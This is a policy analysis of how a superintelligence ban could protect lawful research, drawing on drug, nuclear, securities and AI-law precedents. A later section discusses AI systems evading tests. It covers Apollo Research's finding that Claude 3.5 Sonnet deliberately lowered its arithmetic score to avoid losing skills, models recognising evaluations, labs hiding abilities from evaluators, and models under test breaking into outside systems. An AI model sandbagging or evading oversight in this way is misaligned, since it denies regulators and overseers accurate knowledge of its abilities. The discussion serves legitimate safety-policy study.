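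The Act therefore gives researchers a quicker route if one of three federal departments funds the study or the Food and Drug Administration has cleared the drug for testing in people. Scientists who already hold a registration for Schedule I or Schedule II research can begin 30 days after notifying the DEA, unless the agency moves to stop them. If a scientist has no such registration, the DEA has 45 days to either grant one or begin proceedings to refuse it. The Act also allows one registration to cover several sites in the same city or county, and it lets scientists continue their work temporarily when the government adds the compound they are studying to Schedule I.

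It is too early to say how much time the Act has saved. Its main change is that an experienced researcher can now start work if the agency does not respond, whereas under the old process the research could not begin until an official acted. Privately funded scientists outside the clinical-trial system still have to use the old process, so eligibility for the new one depends more on who funds the research than on its quality.

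### India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and described it as a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised both countries to use what they supplied for peaceful purposes.

India's claim that it had tested a peaceful nuclear explosive in 1974 was less absurd than it sounds now. The United States had carried out 27 tests in its Plowshare programme, which explored using nuclear explosions to dig harbours and release natural gas, and the Soviet Union had a larger programme. In 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would regard any nuclear explosion as a breach of their understanding. India did not accept that reading, and its agreement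 with Canada did not define "peaceful".

Raja Ramanna, who led the scientists behind India's 1974 nuclear test, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb and the test "not all that peaceful". India tested weapons openly the following year. Canada had supplied the reactor before international inspections existed, and had relied on India's promise of peaceful use. Foreign governments could detect the 1974 explosion, but none of them could prove at the time what it was for, because the same device could be used to dig a harbour or destroy one.

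The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which India had not signed, already avoided this problem. It forbids states without nuclear weapons from making them "or other nuclear explosive devices", so a state can't escape by claiming that its device is for mining. After 1974 the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which requires buyers to promise not to use their purchases for any nuclear explosion. Under both rules, states gave up the possible benefits of peaceful explosions, which turned out to be small.

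People who want to ban superintelligence can argue that a finished superintelligence is like a nuclear device. If it is as dangerous as they fear, it makes no difference that its builder wanted to cure cancer or study how to control it. That seems right if one accepts their view of the danger, and it suggests that no purpose should excuse building one. But the argument is weak for precursor traits. A small model that lies about arithmetic can't destroy a city, so a permitted purpose could conceal much less danger.

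### What MIRI's draft would restrict

Article VIII of MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the treaty harder to verify. It gives four examples:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computation needed
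- ways to spread training across scattered machines so that it could escape monitoring, or to evade the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the treaty's technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled, which governments would monitor, or prohibited. States would have to prevent prohibited research and could not assist it, including by funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it. A professor could break the rules by explaining a prohibited method to a class. Export control rules protect researchers who intend to publish their work, but under this treaty publishing prohibited research could itself be an offence.

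The drafters propose to enforce the limits mainly by monitoring people. Inspectors could interview researchers who used to do restricted work, track where they work now, and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. Each country would also need a secure way for scientists to report accidental discoveries. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a much smaller group is critical to progress.

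Scher (2025), one of the treaty's drafters, concedes in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* that verifying the research ban is one of the plan's weak points. Tracking researchers also works only while people do the research. Once AI systems do most of it, inspectors would have to find out what people are asking the models. He points out that American courts have never settled whether the government can make ideas secret from the moment someone thinks of them, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons. A ban on publishing AI methods would raise the same First Amendment question.

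Article VIII has no exemption for safety research. This is odd, because the drafters suggest that governments might lift the treaty once researchers have spent several years successfully solving problems in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of that work would probably be lawful anyway. A scientist who examines the inside of an existing model to see why it lies is not improving how anyone trains models. But if she invented a training method that made models more honest, it might also make them better at everything else, and the division would have to decide whether the method "significantly" raises capabilities.

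### When safety work makes AI more capable

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the first model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in a 2017 paper, partly for safety reasons, because it lets people train a system towards a goal they can recognise but can't write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that evaluators preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same technique, and its success drew a lot of investment into AI.

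Some people who worry about superintelligence conclude that safety researchers helped speed up the race they feared. If that is true, an exemption for safety research could permit much of what a ban is meant to stop.

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, replied in 2023 that the work had sped things up only a little, because others would soon have found similar methods, and that safety researchers needed the technique as a starting point for better ones. The first argument is plausible for an industry in open competition. It is much weaker under a ban, because those others would be breaking the law and an exempt safety researcher might be the only person allowed to make the discovery.

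Another reply is that the method made models easier to use without making them much more capable. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 supports this, finding that human feedback made little difference to the model's exam results, which came mostly from the earlier stage of training. But since 2024 developers have used a related form of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, and it has greatly improved models' mathematics and coding. A regulator who had exempted the whole family of methods in 2022 would have exempted this newer form too.

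A good deal of safety work adds nothing to what a model can do. A test that catches lies or measures whether a model can help make a weapon doesn't teach the model anything. But the label "safety" doesn't reliably identify such work. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and several universities, found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a developer could improve those scores just by building a more capable model.

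The AI companies' plans to automate alignment research are the hardest case for an exemption. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that this was a goal of OpenAI's former Superalignment team and is a key focus of Anthropic's alignment team. An AI that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too, and that ability is one of the precursor traits in the Sanders–Casar bill. The paper calls relying on such a plan "an irresponsible gamble". The companies could sincerely reply that it is the most important safety project there is, and an exemption that depended only on purpose would have to cover it.

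### Drafting an exemption for safety research

The sponsors' summary of the Sanders–Casar bill lists no research exemption. The European Union's exclusions would be too generous for this purpose, since they cover development before a system reaches the market. A narrower clause might protect a laboratory that trains or holds a system with a precursor trait if:

- the work aims to detect, measure or prevent dangerous behaviour in AI systems
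- the laboratory started from a lawful model and used no more than 10²¹ operations to modify it
- the regulator has registered the laboratory, received its protocol at least 30 days before the work began and raised no objection
- the modified model stays on computers that the laboratory controls and has no access to outside networks
- the work does not develop methods for making models generally more capable or cheaper to train

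The condition about purpose excludes obvious pretexts, but the exemption relies mainly on the others, because an inspector can check them. The lying model meets them easily. Tuning the model s1, for example, took at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, a fortieth of the compute limit. The fraudster who copies the model does not qualify because he is not registered. A company that wants to build an automated alignment researcher would probably exceed the compute limit, and would fail the last condition even if it didn't.

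The 30-day rule copies the HALT Fentanyl Act. A regulator who thinks that a single mistake could kill everyone would not want silence to count as permission, and might require laboratories that have never registered before to get written approval. The comparison with drugs is also limited because the DEA can limit the harm by limiting the quantity of a drug, but a thief can copy a model in minutes, and the copy works as well as the original. The clause restricts networks for this reason, and also because models under test broke into other companies' systems in summer 2026.

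The last condition would cause the most disputes. A researcher often can't tell in advance whether a method for making models honest will also make them more capable. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed in 2022 that safety researchers should aim to improve safety relative to general ability. To apply this idea, the laboratory could run a standard set of general benchmarks before and after its changes, and report any method that raised the scores by more than an agreed margin. The researcher would be protected if she reported the discovery promptly and did not publish it until the regulator agreed.

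Requiring a researcher to get approval before publishing would put her at a disadvantage, because academic careers depend on publishing. Universities have long resisted letting sponsors approve their papers, and some have turned down funding over it. A fair compromise might let her publish tests and detection methods freely, and require review only for training methods that raise general ability. Some universities would probably still refuse to take part, and the work would move to companies and government laboratories.

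The compute limit also has a drawback, because experiments on a small model trained to lie may reveal little about how a much larger model would deceive people without being trained to. Researchers need access to the most capable models, but if every registered laboratory held a copy, one of them would eventually lose control of its copy. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using existing models in monitored facilities. A government could therefore let registered researchers run their experiments there, including experiments that modify a model, without letting anyone take a copy away.

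## Safe harbors that protect people who follow set steps

A safe harbor protects anyone who takes the listed steps, whether a safety researcher, a drug chemist or a hobbyist. Their motive does not matter, whereas an exemption for safety research depends at least partly on why a laboratory trained a model.

### The parts of a safe harbor

A safe harbor works best when people can check that they meet its conditions before they act. A developer can check in advance that a training run will use fewer than 10²⁵ operations. If the condition is to "take reasonable precautions", the developer needs the same legal advice as it would without the safe harbor.

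Anyone who claims the protection usually has to prove that they met its conditions, sometimes even in a criminal trial. In Patterson v. New York (1977), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to make defendants prove an affirmative defence, a separate fact that excuses them. Under such a rule, a developer who followed every step but lost the records needed to prove it could go to prison.

Protection also varies in strength. A conclusive safe harbor ends the case once the developer proves that she followed the steps. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that she complied with the law until the other side shows that she didn't. A statute can give still weaker protection by counting her compliance with the steps only as evidence, which a jury weighs with everything else.

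Someone who fails to meet a condition of a safe harbor should be judged under the ordinary law and may still be innocent. But if every other firm in an industry follows the steps, a prosecutor will ask the jury why this one did not. A legislature can forbid that argument, and probably should if the ban carries long prison terms.

### Private share sales under Rule 506

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which is slow and expensive. The Securities Act of 1933 exempts sales "not involving any public offering" but does not define the phrase. In SEC v. Ralston Purina (1953), the Supreme Court considered a feed company that had sold shares to its employees, including an electrician and a stenographer. It held that the exemption depends on whether the buyers can fend for themselves, and that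 the company must prove that they can. The test is sensible, but a company can't easily apply it in advance, and if it guesses wrong the buyers can demand their money back.

In 1982 the SEC adopted a safe harbor, Rule 506 of Regulation D. The SEC (2024) summarizes the main conditions of its two current versions. Under Rule 506(b), a company can raise any amount as long as it does not advertise and sells to no more than 35 non-accredited investors in any 90-day period. An accredited investor is, roughly, someone who earns more than $200,000 a year or has over $1 million, not counting their home. Under Rule 506(c), added in 2013, the company may advertise, but every buyer must be accredited and the company must take reasonable steps to verify that they are.

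Companies use the rule enormously. They made 34,553 offerings under Regulation D in 2025, up from 32,554 the year before, according to *Public & Private Offerings* (2026), a digest of SEC statistics on a securities-law website. Only 374 companies went public in 2025. freewritings.law's *Staff Report from the Office of the Advocate* (2026) gives the money that companies raised between July 2024 and June 2025, leaving out investment funds:

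| Route | Raised | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 506(b) | $378 billion | No advertising |
| Rule 506(c) | $24 billion | Verify that every buyer is accredited |
| Regulation A | $1.2 billion | SEC qualifies the offering first |

Regulation A also caps each offering, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but companies clearly prefer following a list of steps to waiting for an official's approval. The gap between the two versions of Rule 506 is more surprising, since 506(c) lets companies advertise, which ought to be valuable. Habit probably matters, but one common explanation is that a company under 506(b) can usually accept an investor's answers to a questionnaire, while one under 506(c) may have to ask for tax returns.

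A company that breaks a condition of 506(b) can still argue that its sale was private under the 1933 Act itself. Under Rule 508, it also keeps the exemption against a buyer if the slip was minor, the broken condition did not protect that buyer, and the company made a reasonable, good-faith attempt to comply. Selling to too many unaccredited buyers, or advertising at all under 506(b), never counts as minor, and the SEC can still take action over minor slips. A company that advertised under 506(c) and then failed to verify its buyers cannot argue that its sale was private, because it advertised.

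The wealth test is a crude measure of whether investors can fend for themselves, and it has become easier to pass because the SEC has never raised the 1982 dollar limits for inflation. Fewer than 2% of households qualified in the early 1980s, and 13% of the population does now, according to freewritings.law. The mistakes this allows are tolerable because investors who lose money can still sue for fraud, which Rule 506 does not excuse. If a safe harbor let someone build a superintelligence, supporters of the ban would expect everyone to die, so no one could sue afterward.

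### Trading plans under Rule 10b5-1

Insider trading is a closer analogy to a superintelligence ban, because guilt depends on what a person knew. A company's executives own its shares and nearly always know something important that the public doesn't. Until 2000, an executive who wanted to sell shares to buy a house had no reliable way to prove that she wasn't using that information.

Rule 10b5-1, which the SEC adopted that year, lets her schedule her sales in advance. Suppose she instructs a broker in March to sell 10,000 shares on the first Monday of each month from July. In late July she learns that an important drug trial has failed. The August sale goes ahead, and she has a defence if she can show that she made the plan before she knew about the failure, that it fixed the amounts, prices and dates (or a formula for them), and that the sale followed the plan.

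In its original form, the rule required no delay between adopting a plan and trading under it. An executive could also cancel the plan at any time, even while holding secret information, because insider trading requires a trade. *Gaming the System* (2021), by Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, gives an example. A drug company's executive schedules a sale for just before the results of a trial. If she then learns that the trial is succeeding, she cancels and sells later at a higher price. If she learns that it is failing, she lets the sale go ahead before the bad news comes out.

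Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, gave the first large-scale evidence of a problem. He studied roughly 117,000 plan trades by some 3,400 executives and compared their sales with those of colleagues who traded without plans. Executives with plans tended to sell after their companies had done well and before the companies did badly. Over the six months after these sales, the shares fell by about 6% relative to comparable investments, a larger drop than followed their colleagues' sales. The study covered only plans that insiders or their companies had chosen to disclose, which might not have been typical.

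Larcker and colleagues got around this by buying data from a firm that scanned the paper forms on which insiders report sales of restricted stock. Insiders filed 99% of these forms on paper, and the SEC destroyed them after 90 days. The data covered 20,595 plans, 10,123 executives and $105.3 billion of sales between January 2016 and May 2020. Three features marked the suspicious plans:

- Short waits. When the first sale came within 30 days of adoption, the shares then did 2.5% worse than their industry over six months. At 30 to 60 days they did 1.5% worse, and beyond 60 days the effect disappeared.
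- Single trades. Almost half the plans (49%) covered only one sale. Single-trade plans with short waits came before a relative fall of 4%.
- Sales before results. In 38% of plans the first sale came before the company announced results for the quarter in which the executive adopted the plan. The shares then did 2% to 3% worse than their industry.

These averages can't show that any particular executive broke the law, as Larcker and colleagues acknowledge. The typical gain was not huge, at about $14,000 (2.5% of the fastest group's median trade of $573,000).

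Rik Sen, in a paper from New York University, showed that ordinary orders to sell only at a certain price, which many plans contain, can produce the patterns that others took for strategic timing. *When and How Are Rule 10b5-1 Plans Used for Insider Stock Sales?* (Fich, Parrino and Tran, 2023) examined 13,930 sales by chief executives, 8,554 of them under plans, and found that plan sales were generally less opportunistic than other sales. It also found that chief executives could get around the rule's intent by cancelling plans selectively or, when a plan had already fixed the sale date, by using their discretion over what the company reported and when.

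### The 2022 amendments

In December 2022 the SEC tightened the rule, and most of the changes took effect the following February. eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases* (2026), the government's online edition of the regulation, lists the current conditions. Directors and officers must wait to trade until the later of 90 days after adopting a plan or two business days after the company reports results for the quarter in which they adopted it, up to a maximum of 120 days. Other employees must wait 30 days. Directors and officers must also certify that they have no inside information. Insiders generally can't run overlapping plans, and may use only one single-trade plan a year. Changing the amount, price or timing of a trade counts as adopting a new plan and restarts the waiting period. Insiders must act in good faith for as long as the plan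 runs.

*Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) compares 174,634 insider sales from before and after the change. The share of plan sales made within 90 days of the plan's adoption fell from 31.1% to 1.7%, and the sales mostly moved to between 90 and 120 days after adoption. Plan sales also became a weaker sign that the price was about to fall. The share of insider sales made under plans fell only from 52.5% to 50.3%, although the American Bar Association had predicted that people with honest reasons to sell would stop using plans.

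Insiders can still cancel sales plans when they expect good news, and some seem to do so. Kim and colleagues found that share prices tended to rise after insiders cancelled their plans. Companies now have to disclose cancellations, but only in their next quarterly or annual report. Share prices also became slightly less efficient at the firms that the amendments affected most, perhaps because insiders' trades had been giving the market information.

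The evidence on the main result conflicts. In *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten (2025) linked 158,000 sales by executives to the dates of the executives' plans. They agree that the amendments closed the loopholes but find that executives' abnormal returns did not decline. They suggest, among other explanations, that opportunistic trading moved towards the new limits, which fits the bunching just after 90 days.

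Honigsberg and Jackson (2026), in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, add that the legal conditions may not explain all of any improvement. Companies had been tightening their own policies for several years, and law firms were urging them to adopt waiting periods before the SEC required any. Prosecutors also showed that adopting a plan did not guarantee protection. Terren Peizer, the chairman of the health-care company Ontrak, adopted plans in 2021 after learning that its largest customer was likely to leave, and began selling almost at once. A jury convicted him in 2024. The case did not depend on the amendments, because the original rule already denied protection to anyone who made a plan while aware of inside information.

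That condition about knowledge separates Peizer from an executive who merely chose a short wait. The SEC could count the days he waited, but without emails showing what he knew, it would have had a hard time proving that his plan was a sham.

### AI laws that reward compliance

Existing AI laws offer weaker protection than either securities rule. In July 2025, independent experts completed a code of practice for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter promise to write a safety framework, evaluate each model for severe risks such as help with weapons or loss of human control, and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

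The Act lets a provider rely on the code to show that it meets its duties until European technical standards are ready. Following those standards will create a presumption of conformity, but following the code does not. A company that refuses to sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The main benefit of signing is easier dealings with the regulator, which can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta declined to sign and complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

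An earlier version of California's Senate Bill 813 could have given developers a legal presumption in civil suits if an approved private body granted certification, according to an unsigned summary, LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025). Governor Newsom signed a weaker version on 9 September 2026. It requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are expert auditors of AI risk (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Hiring one is voluntary. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

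The signed version is therefore not a safe harbor, because paying for an audit only gives a developer an argument to make to the jury. This is probably reasonable for a law that relies on standards nobody has written yet, since a presumption would have protected developers based on tests that might turn out to be poor. The Act does help keep auditors independent by letting developers pay them market rates but not fees that depend on the result, though an auditor who wants to be hired again may still go easy on a client.

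Texas goes further with its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, which forbids people to develop or deploy AI with the intent to do certain things, such as encouraging suicide or unlawful discrimination. A defendant has a defence if he discovered the violation through his own adversarial testing, or through an internal review while substantially following the federal risk-management framework for AI or a similar one. The attorney general must also give him 60 days to fix the problem before suing. Careful testing can therefore protect a developer in Texas, whereas under the Sanders–Casar bill it awkwardly creates evidence of his own recklessness. But the Texas law punishes intentional misuse with civil fines, so the legislature risked little by offering these protections.

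### A sample safe harbor for a superintelligence ban

A ban could borrow the Texas idea and attach it to conditions as countable as those of Rule 506. The following clause would apply to precursor traits. No court could imprison a developer, or dissolve a company, for training or holding a system with such a trait if the defendant shows that:

- the system took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, including the training of any earlier model it grew out of
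- the developer registered each training run before it began, and reported any run it abandoned and why
- an outside evaluator, chosen by the regulator, tested the system for each precursor trait halfway through training, at the end of training and before release
- the developer kept the logs, the test results and saved copies of the model for five years
- whenever a test score passed the published limit, or the system's behaviour suggested a precursor trait, the developer stopped work on it and told the regulator within 72 hours

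The clause would not protect anyone who knew that a system had a precursor trait and did not report it. As under Rule 508, a developer who had tried in good faith to comply would not lose the defence over a minor record-keeping error, but exceeding the compute limit or skipping a test would always forfeit it. Prosecutors could not use a reported test result as evidence of recklessness.

The clause protects people and companies, but the regulator could still order the developer to shut down or destroy a model that failed a test. Legislators can make this kind of protection more generous because it does not require them to leave dangerous systems running.

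The imaginary drug company is within the compute limit, with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, but it would have difficulty with the test for help with chemical weapons. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery firm, changed their software to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The company's model would fail if the regulator's limit were "can identify a dangerous poison", but it would probably pass if the limit were "helps an untrained person make a weapon more than a textbook would". "Uplift" is still a vague term, but under the clause the argument is about a published test, which the company can read before it buys computing time.

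The company could now bear even a failed test. Suppose it still sees a 2% chance that the regulator will shut its model down. A shutdown would lose it a $20 million project, so its expected loss is $400,000, down from $30 million. The project is still well worth doing after the company spends $2 million on tests and records.

This clause would not protect some developers and researchers. A firm that fine-tunes a GPT-4-sized model into a coding assistant is over the compute limit before it starts. A researcher who deliberately trains a small model to lie would have to stop work when it fails the deception test, so she needs the research exemption instead.

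### A dangerous developer who meets the conditions

A laboratory that wants to build the most capable system it can without risking prison could train with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, use better methods than anyone else, and stop each run just before the test scores reach the published limits. Like the executives who moved their sales to just after 90 days, it would be obeying the law. The regulator can lower the limits, but it will usually lag behind such laboratories.

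The laboratory could also learn the test questions and train the model to answer them badly while leaving the underlying ability intact. Evaluators can prevent some of this by keeping the questions secret and changing them often. A developer who deliberately hides an ability knows that the system has it and so forfeits the protection, though prosecutors would need the sort of evidence they had against Peizer.

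Abandoned runs can be misused in the same way as cancelled trading plans. A laboratory might start twenty runs, drop the seven that began to look alarming and present the other thirteen as a clean record, while keeping what it learned from the seven. The clause therefore requires laboratories to register runs in advance and report each one they abandon. Insiders' cancellations show that a report made months later deters little, so 72 hours would be a better deadline here too.

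A harder case is a model that behaves differently when someone tests it. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The cars had passed every required test, and the deception began to come out because researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust while driving. Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software did, but an AI system might learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, and its developer could then certify it in good faith and be wrong.

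There is experimental evidence that models can lower their test scores when given a reason to, and separate evidence that they can often tell a test from real use. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of multiplication problems. The model normally got 99% right, but its score fell to 34% when it read a document stating that its developers would remove arithmetic skills from any model that scored above 50%. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

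The Apollo experiment is uncomfortably similar to the sample clause, which also penalizes a high score. The clause would be public, and a future model would probably read it during training. Apollo's result does not prove that a model would scheme against a regulator, because the experimenters gave the model the document. Scoring badly at multiplication is also much easier than hiding hacking ability through weeks of varied testing.

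Still, even a modest tendency of this kind would undo most of the tests' value. With ten thousand protected projects and the odds used earlier, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one is dangerous. If the tests catch nine in ten dangerous systems, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1%. If dangerous systems behave well during tests and evaluators catch only one in ten, the chance is 8.6%.

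Evaluators can test an uncooperative model by first training a copy on a few examples of the task, which often brings out a hidden ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that a handful of good examples was often enough to bring out skills that researchers had trained models to hide unless given a password. But those models weren't trying to resist the extra training, and a more capable one might. Evaluators could also examine a model's internal workings instead of its answers, or watch it after release, which is how the researchers caught Volkswagen. Monitoring after release offers little reassurance to people who think we might not recover from even one escape.

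Punishing a developer who looked hard for a fault but had no way to find it seems unlikely to deter anyone. But once the listed tests guarantee protection, a developer has little reason to pay for any others. Legislators could restore that incentive by denying protection to anyone who "should have known" about a fault, but companies' lawyers would then again have to estimate what a court might think. It may be better to pay for the extra searching, for instance by rewarding any developer or outsider who finds a precursor trait that the official tests missed.

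The compute limit does not depend on how a model behaves in tests, so people who distrust the tests will want to lower the limit until no model beneath it could plausibly fool its evaluators. Nobody knows how low that is. If they chose 10²⁴, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, the drug company would be outside the safe harbor and would have to ask for permission or reassurance before it started.

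## No-action letters

A company that falls outside every exemption and safe harbor can still ask the regulator's staff for a no-action letter, which is quicker to get than an advance ruling but gives less assurance. The SEC has the longest record of using such letters for new technology, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has given them to an AI company.

### How TurnKey Jet got its letter

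TurnKey Jet, a Florida charter airline with two business jets, wanted to sell digital tokens that customers could spend on flights. Customers could pay with tokens at any time, while banks send wire transfers only during business hours. But other companies had been selling tokens to speculators, and the SEC regarded many of those tokens as securities, which sellers had to register unless they had an exemption. Under the Supreme Court's test in SEC v. W.J. Howey (1946), a scheme counts as a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others.

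On 2 April 2019 Curry (2019), the company's lawyer, sent the SEC staff a detailed account of the plan. He conceded that customers would be paying money and that a common enterprise might exist, but argued that nobody could reasonably expect a profit:

- A token would always cost one dollar and buy a dollar's worth of flights.
- Holders could spend tokens or pass them on only inside TurnKey's own network.
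- TurnKey would keep customers' money in escrow until they flew, and would build the system with its own money before selling any tokens.
- Buyers would sign a statement that they were not investing.

He also cited earlier letters about sports seat licences, prepaid tuition and prepaid funerals, in which the staff had accepted that buyers wanted the service itself.

The staff agreed the next day. The National Law Review's *SEC Issues TurnKey Jet, Inc. No-Action Letter* reports that their reply noted several of these features, including the fixed price and the limits on transfers. If TurnKey changed any of them, it could no longer rely on the letter. The one-day reply suggests that Curry and the staff had already settled the terms in conversation, so the dates don't show how long it takes to get a letter.

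Commentators disagreed about how much the letter would help other companies. Crowdfund Insider's *SEC Issues First No Action Letter Regarding Tokenization of Digital Asset* (2019) described it as a template. Regulation Tomorrow's *SEC issues first no-action letter for unregulated ICO* (2019) predicted that it would encourage few other sellers, because TurnKey had to meet so many requirements. In a speech in May 2019, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce argued that TurnKey's tokens were so clearly not securities that the letter might lead people to think the law reached further than it did. If a regulator answers only easy questions, companies with slightly harder cases may assume that they need a letter too, which can deter lawful work.

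The staff wrote two similar letters by the end of 2020, to a games company and a virtual-world company, and then apparently none about token sales for almost five years, during most of which the SEC was suing crypto companies. After the SEC's leadership changed in 2025, the staff wrote to DoubleZero, which pays tokens to people who supply fibre-optic links for blockchains, and to Fuse, which rewards energy customers with tokens. People could trade DoubleZero's tokens at changing prices, whereas TurnKey had promised to prevent this with its own. In December 2025 the staff also let the Depository Trust Company, which holds most American shares on behalf of brokers, run a three-year trial of recording ownership on blockchains. The staff had become much more willing to write letters, although the Howey test had not changed.

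### Who can rely on a letter

The SEC publishes its letters, and lawyers use them to judge what the staff will tolerate. The SEC's investor page *No-Action Letters* explains that the staff sometimes let other people rely on a letter if their circumstances are substantially similar. The staff also reserve the right to change their position.

A dispute over the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel showed how little a no-action letter guarantees. In 1991 the company announced that it would not employ gay people and fired several workers. It later withdrew the policy but did not rehire them. A New York City pension fund that owned shares in the company proposed a shareholder vote on banning such discrimination. SEC rules let a company leave out a proposal about its "ordinary business operations", but in 1976 the SEC had announced that proposals with significant policy implications would not count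 as ordinary business. Cracker Barrel asked the SEC's staff whether the agency would act if the company left the proposal out. In October 1992 the staff replied that it would not, and that they would now treat proposals about general employment policies as ordinary business even if these raised a social issue.

The pension fund sued, arguing that the SEC could not drop its 1976 position without consulting the public. The Second Circuit ruled for the SEC in *New York City Employees' Retirement System v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1995) because a no-action letter does not bind the agency, the companies and shareholders involved, or the courts. The commissioners may still sue a company whose plan their staff accepted, and so may shareholders. In a 1986 case against American Brands, a judge found a violation and issued an injunction even though the staff had sided with the company.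 The SEC reversed the Cracker Barrel position in 1998, and companies that had relied on it had to start including such proposals again.

In practice, no-action letters may protect a company better than their formal status suggests. Nagy (1998), in *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters*, observes that many courts accept the letters as definitive without analysing the rules, and argues that they should not. The Second Circuit thought that judges had almost always done their own analysis, but it was discussing only shareholder proposals, while Nagy considers securities law more widely. A company that could lose everything would still be unwise to rely on judges deferring to a letter.

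Outsiders who think the staff have been too generous have little recourse. In *Amalgamated Clothing and Textile Workers Union v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the Second Circuit held that it had no power to review the SEC's decision not to act against a shoe company that had left out a union's proposal. The union could still sue the company, because securities law gives shareholders that right. Under a superintelligence ban, a citizen who objected to a letter would have no legal remedy unless the statute gave private people a right to sue.

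### The staff stop answering

In November 2025 the SEC staff announced that they would stop giving substantive answers to most requests about shareholder proposals for the season ending in September 2026. They had been handling a few hundred such requests a year. The staff cited the backlog from a long government shutdown and the large amount of existing guidance. They would still answer questions about whether a proposal was improper under state law.

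Companies could still get a letter if they stated without qualification that they had a reasonable basis for leaving out a shareholder proposal. The staff would then rely solely on that statement and reply that they did not object. Such a letter shows what the company's own lawyers think, and a shareholder who disagrees has to go to court.

The staff could do this because they have no legal duty to answer. If a ban relied on no-action letters to protect lawful work, that protection would therefore depend on the regulator's budget and workload. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the regulator would be a new department that also had to write safety rules and review applications for advanced AI.

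### Upstart's letters

Upstart is an American company whose AI model estimates how likely people are to repay loans. Banks use the estimates to decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. The model uses education and employment history as well as credit records. This creates a legal risk, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and other characteristics, and a borrower's university may correlate with her race.

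In September 2017 the CFPB issued its first no-action letter, to Upstart. D'Angelo (2017), the official who signed it, wrote that staff had "no present intention" to recommend action under the Act over Upstart's model. He also wrote that staff could revoke the letter at any time for any reason, and that courts and other agencies were not meant to defer to it. In return, Upstart agreed to test how its model affected different groups of borrowers.

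In 2019 the CFPB published some of the results in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a conventional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower. Applicants under 25 were 32% more likely to be approved, and people with credit scores between 620 and 660 were approved about twice as often. Approvals were 23% to 29% higher in every racial, ethnic and sex group that Upstart tested. Upstart produced these figures itself, using a hypothetical conventional model for comparison, and the CFPB did not replicate them.

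The CFPB renewed Upstart's no-action letter in November 2020 on terms better for the company. The agency itself promised not to act and told Upstart that it "may reasonably rely" on the promise (CFPB, 2020). Upstart had to report significant changes to its model before making them.

On 13 April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it wanted to add a large number of new variables to its model (CFPB 2022). The agency asked for more time to review them. According to Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm's 'no action letter' over fair lending laws* (2022), Upstart replied that credit markets were changing fast and that it needed to be able to change its model promptly. It asked for the letter to expire at the end of May, 18 months early. The CFPB treated this as a request to end the letter, and did so on 8 June, eight weeks after the first notice.

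Upstart had launched in 2014 without a letter, and it chose to operate without one again rather than wait. This is some evidence that the letter was useful but not essential. A firm facing the loss of its charter and prison for its managers would probably have waited or left its model alone.

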